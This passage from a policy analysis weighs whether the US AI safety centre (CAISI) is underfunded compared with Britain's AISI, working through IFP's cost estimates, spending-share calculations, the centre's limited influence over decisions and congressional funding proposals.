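| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2M |
| Leadership, support staff, other overheads, contracts, computing | About $32M |
| Total | $84M |

The four groups of tasks come to $52 million, enough for about 149 people at IFP's rate of $350,000 each. IFP then added managers and support staff, and 10 per cent for other overheads. It set contracts and grants at 10 per cent of the resulting sum and computing at 8 per cent. These percentages imply a computing budget of about $5.7 million. At $2.70 per GPU-hour, that would buy 2.1 million GPU-hours, or roughly 4 per cent of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

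IFP also estimated that a limited centre would cost $26 million. It would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but it could not join DARPA's research or work much with companies and foreign partners. The administration's $27 million request for 2027 would pay for roughly this version. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyber attacks on their own.

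Some of IFP's assumptions make the estimate high. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for everyone, while the 34 posts in NIST's 2027 request average about $145,500. At that average, the equipped centre would cost about $63 million. IFP's rate per person already includes running costs, so the extra 10 per cent may count some overheads twice.

Other assumptions make IFP's estimate low. IFP budgets for few people to test general abilities because it thinks companies do this well, and it says research on hidden backdoors could use many more staff than it budgeted for. It also compared its proposed staffing with AISI's, so the estimate partly reflects Britain's staffing as well as the cost of a list of tasks.

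### How much outside help would close the gap

IFP put CAISSI's resources at $15 million in 2026, so to reach the equipped level without a larger budget the centre would need outside help worth:

$84M − $15M = $69M a year

$69M ÷ $350,000 ≈ 197 full-time specialists

Mahmood estimates that CAISSI has 20 to 30 staff, so other agencies would have to lend it seven to ten times that many people. Using NIST's average salary lowers the gap to about $48 million, but that is still around 180 people because each one costs less. The gap has grown since IFP wrote, because the Technology Modernization Fund loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. Without the loan, CAISSI is short $74 million, or 211 specialists.

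The kinds of help that can be priced would cover only a small part of this amount. If CAISSI had ten half-time specialists on free loan ($1.75 million), a new chemistry benchmark from a company every year ($0.9 million) and free use of 20 models at the highest retail estimate ($7.6 million), that help would be worth about $10 million, or 15 per cent of the $69 million. Other agencies would still have to provide about 168 specialists to cover the rest.

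IFP's estimate may already include some of this help, because IFP assumed that other departments would share the work of developing weapons tests. If the $84 million allows for that, subtracting the same help from the gap would count it twice. This is another reason to accept IFP's view that loans from other agencies would not be enough.

The NSA and other security agencies could do more to close the gap by taking over whole tasks. Building and running evaluations accounts for $38.3 million of the $52 million in direct costs, or $62 million of the $84 million total when it is assigned a proportional share of support and computing. If other agencies did half of that work, the gap would shrink from $69 million to $38 million, and if they did all of it, to $7 million. But the benchmark that the June executive order gives the NSA covers only hacking, while CAISI's list also includes biological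 and chemical risks, backdoors in foreign models, and standards that civilian agencies and companies can use.

IFP suggests that NIST could find much of the money by moving funds within its main laboratory account, which IFP puts at about $1.1 billion. That figure overstates how much NIST could move. NIST's tables show $1,249 million for 2026, but $405 million of that is for projects that Congress chose. The $69 million would take 8 per cent of the remaining $844 million, and other NIST research would lose the same amount.

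The weakness of judging a budget by tasks is that somebody has to choose them. The AI Action Plan recommends actions but does not legally require them, and legislators keep adding more. In June, the House Science Committee expanded its bill on CAISSI to include standards for AI agents, research on how models reach their answers and the tracking of automated AI research. Representative Jay Obernolte withdrew his amendment to increase the funding. A government could also close the gap between tasks and budget by giving CAISSI less to do. Mahmood recommends $50–100 million a year but also thinks the centre lacks a focused mission.

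AISI is harder to judge this way because DSIT based the institute's budget on maintaining current operations rather than on a costed list of tasks.

### Matching Britain's share of government spending

IFP also claims that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on CAISSI as Britain does on AISI, the centre would get $850 million a year. It does not give the two government totals behind this figure. The calculation should be:

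US equivalent = AISI's budget × (US government spending ÷ UK government spending)

Scaling AISI's £66 million (about $88.6 million) in proportion to the national budgets gives $850 million only if the American budget is 9.6 times the British one. The figures below assume rounded totals of $7 trillion for US federal spending and £1.35 trillion ($1.8 trillion) for British public spending.

| What the calculation counts as government spending | US equivalent of AISI's budget |
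|---|---|
| Federal spending against all British public spending | About $340M |
| Federal, state and local spending (about $11 trillion) against the same | About $540M |
| Federal spending against a British total of £540 billion | About $850M |

A British total of £540 billion would leave out most spending on pensions, benefits and debt interest. IFP may have used such a figure, but it would then have needed to remove the same items from the American total. If that left about $1.9 trillion of federal spending, the American equivalent would be only $230 million.

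Even $230 million is 23 times CAISI's appropriation, so the American budget still looks small after the correction. The comparison itself is flawed, though, because there is no obvious reason for a safety institute's budget to grow with government spending on things like pensions and roads. A test of whether a model can break into a network costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

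### Adjusted totals for the two countries

Comparing safety spending with public spending on AI gives a more relevant ratio. The tables below add the omitted capacity to each institute's budget, counting supercomputer time at its average cost to the public and excluding model access and company grants because they are not government investment.

| United Kingdom, 2026–27 | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
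|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's budget | £60.0M | £60.0M | £60.0M | Published plan |
| Supercomputer time | £0.5M | £2.7M | £11.0M | Estimated: 1, 5 or 20% of Isambard-AI |
| Staff on free loan | £0 | £1.3M | £2.6M | Estimated: none, 5 or 10 people |
| ARIA's Mathematics for Safe AI | £0 | £14.6M | £14.6M | Published, for 2025–26 |
| Safety research funded by UKRI | £0 | £1.4M | £7.2M | Estimated: 0, 1 or 5% of AI research |
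| Laboratory for AI Security Research | £0 | £2.7M | £8.2M | Published sum, spread over three years or one |
| Other defence and intelligence testing | – | – | – | Unknown |
| Total | £60.5M | £82.7M | £103.6M | |

The middle total is 38 per cent higher than AISI's budget, and ARIA's published spending accounts for most of the increase. Money from the October 2026 Budget will soon matter more than any of these additions. If ministers spread the new sums over three years from April 2027, the budget lines of AISI, the National Agentic Security Unit and the AI Biosecurity Lab will total about £147 million a year.

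| United States, fiscal 2026 | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's appropriation | $10.0M | $10.0M | $10.0M | Published |
| Half of the two-year loan | $0 | $5.0M | $5.0M | Published |
| Rest of NIST's AI line | $0 | $22.5M | $45.0M | Published sum; safety share estimated |
| Staff from other agencies | $0 | $0.2M | $1.8M | Estimated |
| Safety research by other agencies | $0 | $17.9M | $89.3M | Estimated: 0, 1 or 5% of their core AI research |
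| NSA tests of AI models | $0 | $10.5M | $35.0M | Unknown; assumes none, 30 or 100 specialists |
| Total | $10.0M | $66.1M | $186.1M | |

The American range is far wider, and most of the high total is guesswork. Only $60 million of the $186 million comes from published budgets, and much of NIST's share of that $60 million pays for general standards work. No source supports the 5 per cent for other agencies' research, which is included to show the effect of a generous assumption.

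The totals also change the comparison between the two countries. Britain spends about eight times as much as the United States in the low case, 1.7 times as much in the middle case and less in the high case. A claim that Britain takes AI safety several times more seriously therefore depends on leaving out work whose size nobody has published. The British totals also omit some spending, including whatever GCHQ spends on testing.

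### What happens when military AI counts too

Because these totals allow for defence and intelligence testing, the symmetry rule requires adding those agencies' AI spending to the other side of the comparison. The British total here starts with the AI action plan, which averages £500 million a year, and adds UKRI's AI research and the smaller programmes from the table. The American total starts with the $1,834 million proposed for core AI research in 2026 and adds any safety spending not already included.

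Three funding requests are then used to represent American military and intelligence AI: the $9 billion for intelligence computing and the Pentagon's $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure, each spread over five years, and $583 million for the Alpha-1 programme. Together they add about $3.2 billion a year.

| Safety's share of public AI spending | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, without most defence and intelligence AI | 12.1% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
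| US, core AI research | 0.5% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| US, with the three requests | 0.2% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

Counting the omitted capacity raises the American share about sevenfold in the middle case, from 0.5 to 3.6 per cent. Adding the three requests removes most of that gain. If the government spent the $9 billion and the $4.2 billion in a single year, the middle figure would be 0.4 per cent, slightly below the ratio based on CAISI's budget alone.

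These figures are rough because Congress may refuse the requests and some defence research may already be in the core total. The AI side also leaves out other large sums, such as the $5 billion for AI in science that Kovac reported in July. Including them would lower the American share further.

The British share hardly changes in the middle case, because UKRI's AI research adds far more to general AI spending than to safety spending. A full figure for British defence and intelligence spending on AI is missing. If that spending were £500 million a year, the share in the middle case would fall from 12.5 to 7.1 per cent.

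A ratio can show that a government spends too little only if we know what the right ratio is. Britain's 12 per cent is one possible benchmark, but it resulted from a series of budget decisions, and nobody has shown that it is the right amount. The United States would need about $220 million a year to match it on core AI research alone, which is more than even the high total. The right share would presumably rise if AI systems became much more dangerous while AI spending stayed the same.

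### Whether extra money would change anything

A different standard asks how much good the next million would do. IFP calls its $84 million an "exceptional return on investment" and points out that it is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. That shows only that the government could afford it. To estimate a return, one also has to know how often the extra work would prevent harm:

benefit = added chance of finding a serious flaw × chance that someone acts on it × harm avoided

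Suppose an extra $69 million a year raises the chance of finding a serious flaw by 10 percentage points, and that the flaw would cause $10 billion of damage. If officials or companies act on half of such findings, the expected benefit is $500 million. If they act on one in twenty, it is $50 million, which is less than the extra spending. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why some people think CAISI needs authority more than money.

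The best evidence for that view is the government's decision in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models with export controls. CAISSI's parent department, Commerce, formally made the decision, but Transformer reports that CAISSI played only a peripheral part, even though its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. According to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle between people with access to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISSI was similarly marginal when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

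CAISSI apparently had enough money to test the model, but the people making the decision had no duty to use the results, and a larger budget would not have created one. Still, this was one hurried decision, and Transformer's account does not include the test results. Officials may have relied on CAISSI's findings more than outsiders could see.

Power over AI policy has since moved further from CAISSI. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the Director of National Intelligence heads the president's new AI body, which includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary. CAISSI's findings may matter more if those officials ask for them, but it still has no permanent director to press them to do so.

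ABC News contrasts CAISI with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI can test a model, but it cannot set standards that companies must meet, and the administration has stopped it from publishing its assessments.

Difficulty hiring also limits the return. Mahmood blames slow procedures, low pay, and rules that make recruits sell most of their shares in technology companies. An ordinary federal employee can earn at most $250,600 a year, including bonuses, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns over $500,000. NIST left a quarter of its 2025 AI appropriation uncommitted, which is consistent with hiring problems, although delays in awarding contracts could also explain it.

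NIST's targets give a crude measure of what extra money buys. For 2027 they imply $2.75 million per published report on CAISSI's existing budget, and $4 million for each additional report funded by the requested increase. By 2029 the larger budget was to produce 12 reports instead of five, which lowers the cost of each additional report to about $2.3 million. The higher initial cost is plausible, since the centre would be recruiting and building reusable tests. But the number of reports does not measure their effect, and a safety institute that published nothing could still do a great deal of good by getting companies to fix flaws.

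### What a larger budget can buy

Money and authority are more closely linked than this debate suggests. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the government needs money to bring in talented people for tours of duty, because they can easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). An institute with enough specialists can test a model before ministers or presidents have made up their minds, and can write its own tests instead of using those of a company with an interest in the results.

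AISI's example suggests that an institute can gain influence without legal powers. Transformer judges that AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does, but AISI has a far larger budget and more than three times the staff. With only two institutes to compare, we cannot tell how much of AISI's influence comes from money and how much from its ties to the prime minister and GCHQ. AISI lost early access to new models in September 2026, which shows that neither is always enough.

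No budget increase would oblige a company to hand over a model or let CAISI publish against the administration's wishes. More money might even make the centre more cautious, because it would have more to lose if the officials who control its funding disliked a finding.

### Proposals to enlarge or move CAISSI

Congress has considered giving the centre money and authority together. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would authorise $100 million a year for CAISSI from 2027 to 2029. It would also give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The centre could charge large developers fees to cover its costs, so it would depend less on yearly appropriations.

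The draft would also let the Commerce Secretary set experts' pay as high as the vice president's salary, and remove NIST's limit of 15 appointments under a special authority for critical technical experts. CAISSI would have 27 duties, including licensing auditors, examining how AI could help detect fraud and keeping a list of occupations that need training. The $100 million would therefore have to fund more work than IFP included in its estimate. The section that establishes the centre would expire after three years.

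The narrower bill that the House science committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year. Transformer explains that House rules prevented the committee from exceeding that amount because appropriators had set it as the ceiling. Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a larger sum but did not want to endanger the bill. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the bill's cap on technical experts, then withdrew it because he did not yet know how many the centre needed. At the July hearing he said the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

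The same bill orders a study of whether CAISSI should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the energy, defence or state departments, partly because Commerce's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department is the most relevant option for the centre's hidden capacity, because it has supercomputers and nuclear weapons experts that CAISSI could then request from its own department. CAISSI would still compete for them with the department's other programmes, and a move would take up staff time that the small centre could otherwise spend on testing.

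None of these proposals provides money by itself. The Senate's 2027 spending bill gives NIST $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which has no figure for CAISSI.

### How far to trust a comparison of budgets

The case against comparing budgets is strongest for the United States. Estimates of its safety spending range from $10 million to $186 million, and the NSA's share could be almost nothing or several times CAISI's appropriation. A budget figure that might omit nine-tenths of the total is a poor measure of national effort. It is also a poor guide to results, since the June decision depended on who had influence with the president.

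A safety institute's budget can rise while the capacity around it falls. The $16 million for CAISSI was the only programme increase in NIST's 2027 request. NIST proposed to cut $20.4 million from biotechnology and $4.5 million from cybersecurity, two fields in which CAISSI tests models. It planned to keep the staff in both but reduce spending on items such as contracts, grants and equipment. CAISSI's budget would more than double, but that increase does not reflect the cuts to the budgets of colleagues who might help it.

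However, most of the omitted capacity works only if an institute has people to use it, and borrowed specialists are most likely to be recalled in an emergency. A safety institute's own budget, which pays for its permanent staff, is therefore better evidence of what it can do than the total value of everything it might borrow. In Britain, where more of the entries have published figures, the omitted capacity adds only about two-fifths to the budget in the middle case.

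People who disagree about much else have also concluded that CAISI needs more money. IFP, the America First Policy Institute and Obernolte all put the cost of the full job at between $50 million and $100 million a year. They may have influenced one another, and none of them can see the NSA's budget. Kratsios is better placed to know what the security agencies do, and seven weeks after the president gave the NSA its new role, he said that CAISI would benefit from more resources. His view counts for more than an outsider's, although he did not name a sum and officials rarely tell Congress that a programme in their field has too much money.

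Budget comparisons therefore give a roughly accurate picture of CAISI's ability to do its assigned work, but they are a much less reliable guide to how much the American government as a whole spends on AI safety. The published evidence shows that Britain's institute is larger and better supported, but it provides no agreed standard by which the institute's funding is too low. The conclusion about the United States would change if about 170 specialists in other agencies were already doing the work on CAISI's list. Congress could ask the NSA and the Energy Department how many people they have doing that work without asking to see any test questions.
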